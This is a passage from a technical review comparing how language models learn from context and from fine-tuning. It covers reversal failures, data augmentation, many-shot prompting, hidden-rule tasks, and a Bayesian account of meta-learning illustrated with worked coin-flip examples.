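Model size matters too. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, in-context learning did worse than fine-tuning on some parts of the hierarchy, including syllogisms. All of the paper's results come from one family of models.

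In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 invented news items and 375 multiple-choice questions about their consequences, then tested the Chinese Qwen 2.5 models, which have 0.5 to 32 billion weights. One item defines the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models with 3 billion weights or more answered well with the news in context but poorly after fine-tuning on it. The two smallest models did badly even with the news in context. The advantage of context holds outside Google's models, but only in models large enough to reason about what they read.

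### Writing out the inferences before training

If a model can draw the right conclusions in context, it can write them down, and developers can train it on what it wrote. Lampinen and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the local version, the model rewrote one sentence at a time, guided by a prompt with sample inferences. Given "trillips are taller than zax", for example, it should add that zax are shorter than trillips. In the global version, the model read the entire training set, then one document from it, and wrote out everything that followed from the two together. The team added the texts from both versions to the fine-tuning data.

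Augmented fine-tuning came close to in-context learning's near-perfect score on the celebrities. It beat in-context learning on the nonsense comparisons and syllogisms, and in many parts of the hierarchy. The added texts contain no new facts about the invented world, so the two methods still work from the same facts. They don't use the same amount of compute, because the global version of augmentation has the model reread the full dataset for every document.

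This result helps explain the gap. The same weights, trained the same way, can store "zax are shorter than trillips" and use it if the sentence is in the training data. So the weights have room for the conclusion and gradient descent can put it there, but ordinary fine-tuning never requires the model to predict it. In context, the model draws the conclusion when the question comes up, but with augmentation it does so beforehand.

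However, the inference has to be made in advance for every fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that after training that fixed the reversal curse, a model's internal states for a fact and its reverse were still far apart. A linear classifier also couldn't tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to another fact, which was unrelated for Gemma and about the same entity for BERT. The models seem to have stored the reverse as a separate fact, though this test could have missed a more complicated link between the two.

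Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two invented hierarchies and augmented the data for only one. On the other, the model did no better than with plain fine-tuning. On the augmented hierarchy, it improved on strict reversals, but they think this was because some augmented texts repeated the test questions exactly. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, don't need a model to write the inferences. They train on every text both forwards and with its word order reversed, keeping names intact. This method covers all the training data, but the only inferences it adds are reversals.

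The layout of the added texts also matters. In Lampinen and colleagues' hierarchy, augmentation worked better when each sentence was a separate training example. Park and colleagues found a more extreme effect when they trained Qwen on questions and answers about a news item. The model learned well from the questions and answers alone, but learned almost nothing when the news item came first in the same training example. With the news in context, the model could already predict the answers, so the error was small and the gradient steps barely changed the weights. In-context learning can therefore interfere with learning through the weights. Textbooks often have the same layout, with a definition followed by its applications.

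For the derivatoids, Lampinen and colleagues added to each training example a remark about what kind of functions it combined. This helped with eight examples, but only if the remark came before the answer. This suggests that the model used the remark as a reasoning step when it answered, and that the extra text by itself did little to improve what the model learned in its weights. Remarks written by a language model didn't help.

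### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, tested storage and retrieval separately in Pythia-410M, a small open model. They first trained one copy on the capitals of invented countries in five wordings, such as a question or a short dialogue, and another copy only on plain statements. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all as plain statements.

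Both copies could complete "The capital of X is" almost every time. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen before, the copy that had seen only statements scored 0 percent and the other scored 97.7 percent. Four times as much training on the new capitals left the first copy at zero. Earlier practice with currencies instead of capitals raised the score to 90 percent, and even practice with the wrong capitals raised it to 64 percent. So the practice taught a way of retrieving facts that carried over to the new capitals.

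Jang and colleagues then took the model's internal state just before the answer on the prompt that worked and inserted it into the run on the prompt that failed. Accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3 percent. The fact was already in the weights, but the model couldn't retrieve it when the prompt was worded differently.

This doesn't fully explain reversals. In every wording the country came before the capital, so the experiment changed the form of the question but not its direction. Practice with other facts also seems to help much less with direction. Berglund and colleagues included some facts in both orders, and Coda-Forno and colleagues included thousands of such facts in one dataset, but next-token models still failed to reverse the rest. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports a preliminary exception. Qwen2.5-1.5B memorized 100 mother-child pairs and was then trained to reverse 50 of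 them. The more thoroughly it had memorized the pairs, the better it reversed the other 50. This result covers only one relation in one small model, but it suggests that practice reversing some facts can sometimes help a model reverse others.

Facts that a model learned separately are also hard to combine. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that four models, including GPT-4o, recalled individual fine-tuned facts perfectly. When a question needed two of those facts and the model had to answer immediately, accuracy was no better than chance. The models did well when they could write out their reasoning, because this puts the first fact in the context, where the model can use it to look up the second.

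Chaudhry and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason in this way about fine-tuned facts. The trained model then did about as well on syllogisms as with the whole dataset in context. The skill also carried over to the second hierarchy, where augmentation had failed.

Strict reversals improved less. When asked which celebrity swam with the Kraken, the model went through the names it remembered, recalled what each person was known for, and rejected those that didn't fit. Each of these steps goes from name to description, the direction that training covered. This method works only if the model recalls both the right name and the correct description, and it scored well below in-context learning. But any success means the weights contained the needed information.

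### Latent learning

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) treats the reversal curse as one case of a broader weakness in latent learning, which means picking up information that isn't useful for the current task but may be for a later one. The term comes from experiments on rats in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but ran straight to them when they later became hungry or thirsty.

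The paper sets out four situations, using the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle":

| Question | With the sentence in context | From the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Answered | Answered |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Answered | Usually not answered |

Only the bottom right cell tests latent learning. The other three show that the model has learned the sentence and how to reverse it.

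The paper shows the same pattern without reversal. The team trained transformers from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each of which translates 40 symbols into others. Some entries appeared in a codebook's definition, but the training data never used them to encode a message. The model memorized these entries well enough to recite the definition, and it could encode with them when the definition was in context. Without the definition in context, it scored close to zero on messages made from them.

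Agents in small simulated mazes had a related problem. They learned to reach 15 objects in each maze but were much worse at finding 5 others they had often passed.

Putting the relevant training document back into the context almost completely solved the codebook and simple reversal tasks, and helped moderately in the mazes. The experimenters chose the documents themselves, which avoids the hard problem of finding the right ones. Irrelevant documents didn't help much, so the gain came from the content and not merely from having more text.

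The retrieved documents helped only because some of the original training texts stated a relation and its reverse together, which gave the model practice in using one part of a text to predict another. Without such texts, accuracy fell to about 12 percent on held-out reversals and about 6 percent on the codebooks, even with the right document in context. The model has to learn to use context flexibly, and it learns this through weight updates on suitable texts.

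### Unstated facts that fine-tuned models do infer

Fine-tuned models can sometimes infer facts that their training text doesn't state. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between known cities and cities labelled only with names like "City 50337", which stood for Paris. The statements never gave the labelled cities' real names, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away from them. After about 5,000 statements per labelled city, the model could name the real city 56 percent of the time without writing out any reasoning. It could also often pick out a typical food from that city.

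GPT-3.5 also learned simple functions from pairs of inputs and outputs. It could then write a definition of the function and find an input from an output, although the training examples only went from input to output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model avoided the reversal curse here because it had already learned during pretraining how to invert simple functions.

These successes fit the explanation based on training loss. Treating City 50337 as Paris improves the model's predictions for thousands of training statements, so gradient steps move the weights toward making that connection. Learning the reverse of the fact about Daphne Barrington improves no training predictions. Once the model has connected City 50337 to Paris, it can answer the food question using what it learned about Paris in pretraining, whereas the two-hop questions it failed required two new facts.

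Fine-tuning also beat in-context learning on every task where Treutlein and colleagues compared them, but the comparison favoured fine-tuning. The model trained on thousands of examples, while its context window held at most 200, and it had to answer without written reasoning. The team chose the tasks to show what fine-tuning can do and made no special effort to improve the in-context results. Going from 10 to 200 examples barely helped GPT-3.5, so more text alone might not have closed the gap, but GPT-4 did better in context in early trials. Five thousand short statements would easily fit in a current model's context, and a fairer test would provide all of them and let the model reason in writing before it names the city.

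## Learning a task from labelled examples

Labelled examples pair inputs with their correct answers, and the model has to infer the task from them, whereas a fact can be stated in full in one sentence. In-context learning often works better than fine-tuning when there are only a few examples, but fine-tuning usually does better with many. The number of examples at which fine-tuning overtakes in-context learning depends on the task, the model and how thoroughly the experimenters trained it.

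### Thirty examples or a hundred and fifty

Bornschein and colleagues compared in-context learning with weight updates on Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that were difficult for language models in 2022. In one task, the model is given a list of steps and turns and must say whether they lead back to the starting point. In another, it must supply the brackets that close an unfinished sequence. Most tasks come with 250 examples, of which the team kept 100 for testing and used up to 150 for learning. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, giving the models examples but no description of the task. Scores are accuracies averaged over all the tasks.

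| Model size | 30 examples, in context | 30 examples, fine-tuning | About 150 examples, in context | About 150 examples, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 37.2% | 27.3% | 37.6% | 50.7% |
| 9 billion | 57.1% | 52.8% | 56.6% | 69.7% |
| 27 billion | 64.6% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 72.6% |

The extra examples changed in-context learning's scores by at most half a point, even when the best result was chosen from prompts with up to 100 examples. Fine-tuning gained 10 to 23 points from the same data.

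In-context learning's lead at 30 examples is fragile, though. In the largest model it is 2 points, about the same as the uncertainty in the fine-tuning score. In the 9-billion-weight model, low-rank adaptation raised the fine-tuning score at 30 examples from 52.8 to 59.1 percent, above the in-context score. The best single fine-tuning setting across all tasks was 15 passes through the data at every model size. That was the most the team tried, so longer training might have helped.

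The smallest fine-tuned model probably did poorly partly because its answers had the wrong form. One task asks which of two sentences has its adjectives in the natural order, so guessing gets half of them right. The model, which has 2 billion weights, averaged 1.4 percent on this task over the course of training, which suggests that it rarely gave a valid answer. Examples in the prompt show the expected form immediately.

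On 11 other language tasks, most with only 50 examples, in-context learning and fine-tuning scored within one percentage point of each other in the two larger models. In the smallest model, fine-tuning led by 77.7 to 74.9 percent. So there is no fixed number of examples at which fine-tuning becomes the better method.

### When the task is new to the model

The gap is much larger on Parity-20, a test Agarwal and colleagues devised in 2024. The model reads 20 binary digits and after each one must say whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. For the digits 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct answers are odd, odd, even, odd. A response counts only if all 20 words are right, which would happen about once in a million attempts if the model guessed.

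Bornschein and colleagues found that the largest Gemma-2 model barely reached 2 percent accuracy with 300 examples in its context, but got every sequence right after fine-tuning on about 100. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model, reached about 20 percent with 100 examples in context. That is far better than guessing, so it learned something from the prompt, but it needed many more examples than fine-tuning to get close to a perfect score.

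In-context learning also does badly when the examples contradict what the model expects. The team swapped the answers in the task about returning to the starting point, so that "No" meant yes. In-context learning did very poorly with the swapped labels, and both methods that updated the weights did much better. Telling the fine-tuned models that all answers were flipped helped them considerably.

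Translation gave the opposite result. With up to 1,000 sentence pairs, weight updates added little to in-context learning for translation from English into Kurdish. Fine-tuning made translations from Kurdish and Bemba into English slightly worse. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the model already had most of its translation skill from pretraining, that the new sentences were too few to add much, and that gradient steps made its English somewhat less polished.

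The same idea fits the results of the other two tests. A few examples are enough to show a model which of its existing skills to use, but they are much less effective at teaching it a new skill or overriding a strong habit.

### Training on prompts that contain examples

The two methods can also work together. Bornschein and colleagues put several other examples, with their answers, before each new training example, then take a gradient step that makes all the answers in the prompt more likely. At test time, the model again has examples in its context, so it can use both its changed weights and the prompt.

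| Model size | 30 examples, better single method | 30 examples, combined | About 150 examples, better single method | About 150 examples, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 37.2% | 55.3% | 50.7% | 67.5% |
| 9 billion | 57.1% | 68.7% | 69.7% | 78.7% |
| 27 billion | 64.6% | 72.3% | 72.6% | 81.8% |

With 30 examples, a 9-billion-weight model using the combined method beat 27-billion-weight models using either method alone. With about 150 examples, the 27-billion-weight model beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 76.6 percent with examples in context. On Parity-20, the combined method needed about 30 examples for a perfect score, roughly a third as many as fine-tuning alone.

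The prompts don't have to be long. On eight of the tasks, most of the gain came from the first example in the prompt, and scores levelled off or fell beyond about five examples. The combined method also gets more training from each pass through the data, because every prompt contains several answers to learn from. Plain fine-tuning was still improving at the longest training the team tried, so some of the combined method's lead may come from this extra training, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

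The team also tried Qwen-3 models on five of the tasks, in 2,400 fine-tuning runs, but they give scores for only one, which asks whether a sentence about sports is plausible. With 100 examples, the combined method brought a model with 1.7 billion weights to 58 percent. A model with 30 billion weights, learning in context, stayed around 47 percent however many examples it got. The question has only two answers, so the large model did no better than guessing and the small one only a little better. This is weak evidence that the method carries over to other models.

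Plain fine-tuning can make a model worse at using examples in its context. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of a task. The original model generally did better with more in-context examples, but the fine-tuned models gained little from them and often did worse than with none.

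The combined method avoids this only if the training prompts contain the right kind of examples. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on translation, database queries and command parsing, using four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. When the training prompts held randomly chosen examples, as in Bornschein and colleagues' experiments, the models gradually stopped using their context, because training without relevant examples doesn't teach a model to use them. When given a closely related example at test time, these models gained almost nothing from it and did worse than models with plain fine-tuning.

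Models trained only with very similar examples learned less of the task in their weights and tended more to copy answers from the prompt. Malu and colleagues got the best results across the whole range by mixing random and similar examples. Some prompts had random examples, some had similar ones, and some had one similar example among random ones, so that the model had to find it.

### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

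By 2024, context windows were long enough for many-shot prompting, which puts hundreds or thousands of examples into the context. Agarwal and colleagues tried it on tasks including their parity test and found that scores rose with the number of examples.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) compared in-context learning directly with fine-tuning in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*. They used versions of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, including one that could read 80,000 tokens. The main tasks were sorting questions and customer requests into 6 to 151 categories. For the 80,000-token model, increasing the number of examples in context from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points, and accuracy kept rising past 2,000 examples on some datasets.

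This seems to contradict the flat scores on Big-Bench Hard. But ten examples can't cover all 151 categories, so each new example is likely to add something. Many Big-Bench Hard tasks have only a few possible answers and are difficult because of the reasoning they require. A model probably learns little from a hundredth example of the same puzzle that it didn't learn from the tenth.

With few examples, in-context learning was generally more accurate than low-rank adaptation, and on most datasets low-rank adaptation never matched it, even as the number of examples grew. Full fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on most datasets, but it required far more examples than would fit in the context. On the dataset with 151 categories, neither kind of fine-tuning beat in-context learning with the same number of examples. Bertsch and colleagues point out that a user who cares about running costs might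 still prefer a model fine-tuned on 4,096 examples to one that must process 1,000 examples with every question.

To study how the model used so many examples, the team also restricted attention so that each example could attend only to nearby ones, while the test question could still attend to all of them. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the model mostly finds relevant examples when it reaches the question, rather than gradually building up a rule.

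However, sorting 1,169 examples by category lowered accuracy by 25.7 points. Fine-tuning programs normally shuffle their data, so this weakness mainly affects in-context learning.

Larger models levelled off sooner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights improved at first on the 151 categories, but gained little from further examples. In some experiments, adding examples lowered scores. According to *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in context matched fine-tuning on 5,000, but in-context scores fell sharply once the prompt had more than 900. Fine-tuning kept improving with more data. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) mentions that Agarwal and colleagues also sometimes got their best result before reaching the largest number of examples they tried.

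Newer models can read much longer prompts, but they don't reliably learn more from them. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Six of its datasets require the model to find a pattern in a long series of observations. In one, the model reads a chess player's past games and predicts that player's next move in a new position. In another, it learns how a made-up reviewer ranks papers. The patterns differ from one test case to the next, so the model can't have learned them in pretraining.

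Some strong models improved for a while between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, but most then got worse, even though more observations should in principle make these tasks easier. With 512,000 tokens, many of the leading models barely beat simple baselines, especially in forecasting. Some of these tasks, such as predicting share prices, may offer little to learn. But the models also made plain mistakes. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B identified two examples in which the answer matched the last number of the input, then ignored all the others.

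Yen and colleagues also found that models trained to reason at length often did worse than the base models they were built from. Some ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. The results show that a model with a large context window won't necessarily learn from everything in it. The team didn't fine-tune any model on the same observations, so the results don't show whether weight updates would have done better.

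### Rules hidden in the examples

Some tasks have a pattern that nobody states and that makes them much easier. Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, tested whether models would pick it up. In their arithmetic task, for example, one of the sums is

$$(1+6)+(-3+3)\times(-1-3+9-5)=7$$

The second bracket is zero in every example, so a model that detects this can skip the long third bracket. The other tasks had similar shortcuts. Programs contained functions that didn't affect the output, logical expressions had parts that determined the answer on their own, and lists of connections between cities contained a short route.

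In all seven models, in-context learning with up to 32 examples beat fine-tuning with 1,600 on the programs, the logical expressions and the city connections. Yi-6B answered 98.0 percent of the city questions correctly with in-context learning, compared with 52.5 percent with fine-tuning. On arithmetic, fine-tuning won in four of the seven models, often by a lot. Qwen1.5-1.8B scored 89.9 percent with fine-tuning and 63.4 percent with in-context learning.

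Ghosh and colleagues criticize this study for fine-tuning for a single epoch. Yin and colleagues partly answer the concern by showing that accuracy in one model had levelled off after about 100 of the 200 steps. But their schedule lowered the learning rate steadily towards the end, which tends to flatten a curve anyway, so a second and third epoch might have changed the result. The smaller models' scores are also hard to interpret, because several of them scored between 20 and 45 percent with either method on the true-or-false questions about cities, which is worse than guessing.

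The study is therefore good evidence that a model can learn a hidden pattern from a few examples in its context, but much weaker evidence that it can't do so through fine-tuning.

Ghosh and colleagues gave fine-tuning a fairer chance, with many more epochs, in their artificial languages. A grammar generates every valid string through a series of random choices. In one of the languages, the smallest pieces are pairs and triples of digits:

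| Piece | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 1 | 1 2 3 |
| B | 6 5 | 6 4 5 |
| C | 9 8 7 | 8 7 |

Each block contains all three pieces in one of the permitted orders, so the order B, A, C might give "6 5 3 1 8 7". Further rules combine the blocks into strings of 30 to 72 digits. The model receives between 1 and 1,024 valid strings and no explanation.

The team tested the model on new valid strings and on invalid copies of them, each made with one random change that broke the rules, such as replacing a digit. The score is the chance that the model gives a random valid string a lower loss than a random invalid one. A model that has learned nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

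All 18 models, from six families and with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, for example 512. Their in-context scores varied widely. With up to 32 strings, the Qwen and Mistral models averaged 0.78 and the Llama-3 models only 0.59. Larger or newer models weren't always better, and Llama-2-7B, for instance, scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B. When the test strings came from the same language as the examples, most models scored higher with fine-tuning than in context, and the gap grew with the number of examples. In-context learning came close to fine-tuning only in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

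The choice of symbols also affected in-context learning. The team kept the grammar the same but replaced the digits with Latin letters, or with tokens that the models had hardly seen in pretraining. In Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuning did about equally well with all of them, while in-context learning varied much more and did worst with the rare tokens. Since the grammar didn't change, this difference must come from how familiar the symbols are to the model. Familiarity may also explain why results vary so much within a model family, since developers change the pretraining data from one version to the next.

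For the out-of-distribution test, the team made five languages by changing between one and five rules of the grammar the model had already learned. Both methods did well only on the language with one changed rule, so their tie on the other four mostly means that neither generalized.

Results on natural language are more mixed. Yang and colleagues tested fine-tuned Llama-2 models on texts from a new source and compared them with the original model given examples in context. The fine-tuned models were better at recognising paraphrases and logical consequences, but worse at writing summaries and questions. They had thousands of examples while the prompts had at most seven, so their losses are more informative than their wins. Yang and colleagues suggest that a fixed set of labels transfers easily to new texts, while a model that has learned to write one kind of summary tends to keep writing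 that kind.

### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

Two learners can be equally accurate and still have learned different things. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, the strings that were hard for a fine-tuned model were also fairly hard for the same model learning in context when neither had learned the language well. This overlap shrank as both improved.

Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) showed such differences in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, using a task simple enough to draw. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the answer is one of two meaningless labels, "Baz" or "Rud". When the pairs are plotted on a square grid, a straight line separates the two labels, and the learner has to work out where that line runs. If the line runs at 45 degrees, the label depends on which number is larger, while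 if it is horizontal or vertical, the label depends on only one of the numbers.

The team mainly used Llama-3-8B, with up to 200 examples of each label. For each number of examples, they either put the examples in the context or fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them, then tested the model on all 10,000 possible pairs. Accuracy was similar for the two methods and rose at a similar rate as examples were added, though the fine-tuned model was more confident in its answers.

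The model's errors in context followed two patterns. It tended to give a pair the same label as an example that shared one of its numbers. It also tended to compare the two numbers, even when that wasn't the rule. When the true line was at 30 or 60 degrees, the line that best fitted the model's answers was shifted towards 45 degrees. Horizontal, vertical and 45-degree lines were also easier to learn than others with fine-tuning, but the pull towards 45 degrees was weaker.

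These habits probably come from pretraining, since text often compares numbers. Qwen3-8B and two Gemma 3 models had them too, especially with few examples. The habits were weaker but still present when adjectives ordered from "abysmal" to "amazing" replaced the numbers.

Label order could completely mislead the model. When "Baz" and "Rud" alternated strictly in the context, the model continued the alternation and gave every new pair the next label in line, even pairs it had just seen with the other label. Both labels were equally common and each example was correct, so the prompt contained enough information to learn the task, but the alternation was an easier pattern to follow. When the order repeated only after eight examples, the effect was small or absent.

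Confavreux and colleagues then compared the model's internal states for different pairs. After fine-tuning, the states had collapsed by the middle layers into two groups, one for each label, that pointed in opposite directions. With the examples in context, the states stayed varied and still reflected the particular numbers. Low-rank adaptation made the collapse milder, and freezing the output layer didn't prevent it.

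The collapse does no harm on this task, because the model needs only the label. It could hurt on other tasks, since a state that contains little more than "Baz" is of little use for answering a different question about the same two numbers. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that this could explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalize less well, but they found only a correlation. They didn't change the internal states to test whether generalization would change too.

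### Rules or similar examples

The idea that the two methods might generalize in different ways goes back to Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. They wanted to know whether a model applies a rule or compares a new case with the examples it has seen. Their test needs only three kinds of training example. In a version with shapes and colours, and made-up labels, it could look like this:

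| Object | Label |
|---|---|
| Red circle | dax |
| Blue circle | dax |
| Blue square | wug |
| Red square | ? |

The simplest rule is that circles are "dax" and squares are "wug", which makes the red square a "wug". A learner that goes by similarity should pick each label about half the time, because the red square has the colour of one "dax" and the shape of the "wug".

Chan and colleagues first trained small transformers from scratch on abstract objects with two features. Models that learned the labels through weight updates always followed the rule. To test in-context learning, the team trained models on many short sequences whose labels changed every time, so the models had to read the labels from the context. These models split their answers evenly between the two labels, as a learner relying on similarity would.

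A language model with 70 billion weights behaved differently. When given words for shapes and colours in its context, it followed the rule more often than similarity alone would predict, though not always. A model with 7 billion weights did so less often, and one with 1 billion relied almost entirely on similarity. The team didn't test what the language models learn through weight updates, because that would have required retraining them, so the two ways of learning can be compared directly only in the small transformers.

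This helps reconcile the early result with later ones. Lampinen and colleagues found that Gemini generalized more broadly in context than after fine-tuning, which looks like the reverse of what the small transformers did. But Gemini was trained on a huge amount of text, while the small transformers were trained only to match labels within a short sequence. Either strategy would have worked for that task, so their training did not favor learning rules.

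Chan and colleagues checked this by changing a small transformer's training sequences so that only the rule led to the right label. Afterwards, the transformer also applied the rule to new sequences, using examples it had seen only in its context. Making the small transformers larger without changing their training data had no such effect.

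## How training on many tasks produces a fast learner inside the network

Chan and colleagues changed how a small transformer generalized from its context by changing its training sequences. Training data can also make a network learn quickly from its context. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights only slightly, but after enough sequences from enough different tasks, a network can learn a new task from a handful of examples. Researchers sometimes set up this process, called meta-learning, on purpose, but it also happens in ordinary pretraining because a large collection of text contains many different tasks.

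### What the training loss rewards

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe meta-learning as a repeated loop. The training program clears the network's memory, picks a task at random and generates a sequence of items from it. The input doesn't name the task, so the network predicts each item only from the ones before it. The program then takes a gradient step to improve those predictions.

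Elmoznino and colleagues point out that the loss on one sequence, summed over its items in bits, is the prequential code length of that sequence for a learner that stores what it has learned in the network's activations. The weights stay fixed throughout the sequence, so the network can adapt its later predictions to the task only by using the earlier items. The sum includes the loss on every item, so a network that predicts poorly until it has seen a hundred examples has a higher total than one that predicts well after a few. Minimizing the average loss over many tasks therefore favors networks that learn quickly.

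To find the best possible predictor, let $P(\tau)$ be how often task $\tau$ comes up in training and $P(x\mid\tau)$ the probability that it produces the sequence $x$. To someone who doesn't know the task, the sequence has the probability

$$P_{\text{mix}}(x)=\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,P(x\mid\tau)$$

Let $P_\theta(x)$ be the network's probability for the same sequence. The network's average loss then splits into two parts:

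$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P_\theta(x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P_{\text{mix}}(x)}\right]+\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

The first part doesn't depend on the weights. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if the network gives every sequence the same probability as the mixture does. The mixture is therefore the unique best predictor, and it predicts the next item like this:

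$$P_{\text{mix}}(x_n\mid x_{<n})=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid x_{<n})\,P(x_n\mid x_{<n},\tau),\qquad P(\tau\mid x_{<n})\propto P(\tau)\,P(x_{<n}\mid\tau)$$

where $x_{<n}$ stands for the items before $x_n$. This is Bayesian inference. It starts from how common each task was in training, which is the prior, gives more weight to tasks that explain the items so far, and averages the tasks' predictions by those weights. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, used this framework to explain why meta-trained networks learn from so few examples.

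Training can produce a fast learner even though training itself is slow. The learning rate limits how far the weights move after each training sequence, but not how strongly the trained network reacts to one more item in its context. After millions of small updates, the network can have weights that let a single example in the context completely change its prediction.

Since $P_{\text{mix}}(x)$ is at least $P(\tau)P(x\mid\tau)$, the best inner learner needs at most $\log_2(1/P(\tau))$ more bits over the whole sequence, however long it is, than a predictor that knows the task from the start. That is 1 bit with two equally common tasks and about 20 bits with a million. The guarantee doesn't cover a task that never came up in training, because $P(\tau)$ is then zero.

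A real network reaches this ideal only if some setting of its weights can compute the mixture and training finds that setting. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) state both conditions in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*. In their experiments, the conditions held well enough for a hard problem, predicting flips of a coin whose bias changed without warning. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, and it predicted as well as the best possible algorithm for those sequences.

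Training data are also finite. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) notes that the loss on a finite set of sequences is lowest for a model that reproduces exactly how often each sequence occurs. Such a model would have memorized its data and could not predict new sequences. Training therefore produces a useful inner learner partly because it stops short of the exact minimum.

### An example with two kinds of coin

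Suppose that every coin in training has either a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of heads, and that both kinds are equally common. The ideal inner learner begins at 0.5. After one head, the probability that it has the 0.9 coin is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9$$

so its probability for another head is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$.

For comparison, a second learner has a single weight $z$, predicts heads with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and takes one gradient step after each flip. It starts at $z=0$, so its first prediction is also 0.5. After a head, the gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)=-0.5$, so a step at a learning rate of 0.1 moves $z$ to 0.05 and the prediction to about 0.51.

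| Flips so far | Inner learner's probability of heads | Gradient learner's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One head | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Two heads | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| A head, then a tail | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fifty heads | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The gradient learner needs about 50 heads in a row to reach the prediction the inner learner made after one. On a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the gradient learner loses roughly 15 bits more while learning than a predictor given the coin's bias, and the inner learner loses at most 1 bit more.

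Now give both learners a fair coin. The inner learner has no way to represent one, because fair coins never came up in training. Its odds for the 0.9 coin over the 0.1 coin are $9^{h-t}$ to 1 after $h$ heads and $t$ tails, so a lead of just two heads gives odds of 81 to 1. Over a long run of fair flips, the two counts are rarely that close. The inner learner is almost always nearly certain that it has one of the two biased coins, so it predicts about 0.9 for one side and is wrong half the time. Its average cost per flip tends to

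$$\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.9}+\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1}\approx1.74\text{ bits}$$

Always giving heads a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit. The gradient learner's loss stays at about 1.01 bits with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and approaches 1 bit if the rate shrinks slowly enough. Starting at 0.5 helped it, but it would reach the same losses from any starting point.

More flips don't help the inner learner. In the long run, it does worse than a constant guess of one half on any coin whose chance of heads is between about 27 and 73 percent. The prior causes both its speed and this failure. A network trained on coins of every possible bias would eventually predict a fair coin correctly, but its early predictions would be more cautious, with only a 0.67 probability of heads after one head.

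Genewein and colleagues tested the limits of such a prior with small transformers and LSTMs trained on coins of every bias. They looked for prompts that would make the trained networks predict well in new situations. For a single coin with a 0.2 chance of heads, they found one made of freely chosen vectors of numbers instead of real flips. For a mixture of 0.2 coins and 0.8 coins, no prompt matched the ideal predictor, but updating the weights could. Under the network's prior, any series of flips produces a distribution over biases with a single peak, and the mixture requires two. Updating the weights can succeed because it can change the prior itself, which a prompt cannot do.

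### A different learner, not only a faster one

Elmoznino and colleagues compared trained inner learners with ordinary gradient descent on three kinds of problem: fitting straight-line relationships, fitting sums of sine waves, and a task based on the game Mastermind. In the Mastermind task, the learner is given random guesses at a hidden eight-digit code and the number of digits each guess got right. For each kind, they trained a transformer on many problems and tested it on new ones. The gradient descent learner was a small network that started from random weights on every problem.

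With few examples, the transformer predicted new cases better than gradient descent on all three. With many, gradient descent caught up, and on Mastermind it overtook the transformer. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that the transformer underfits because it must process all the examples in a single pass, while gradient descent can go over them as often as needed. Only the transformer had practised on similar problems, so the test measures the benefit of that practice and isn't data-matched in the sense used earlier.

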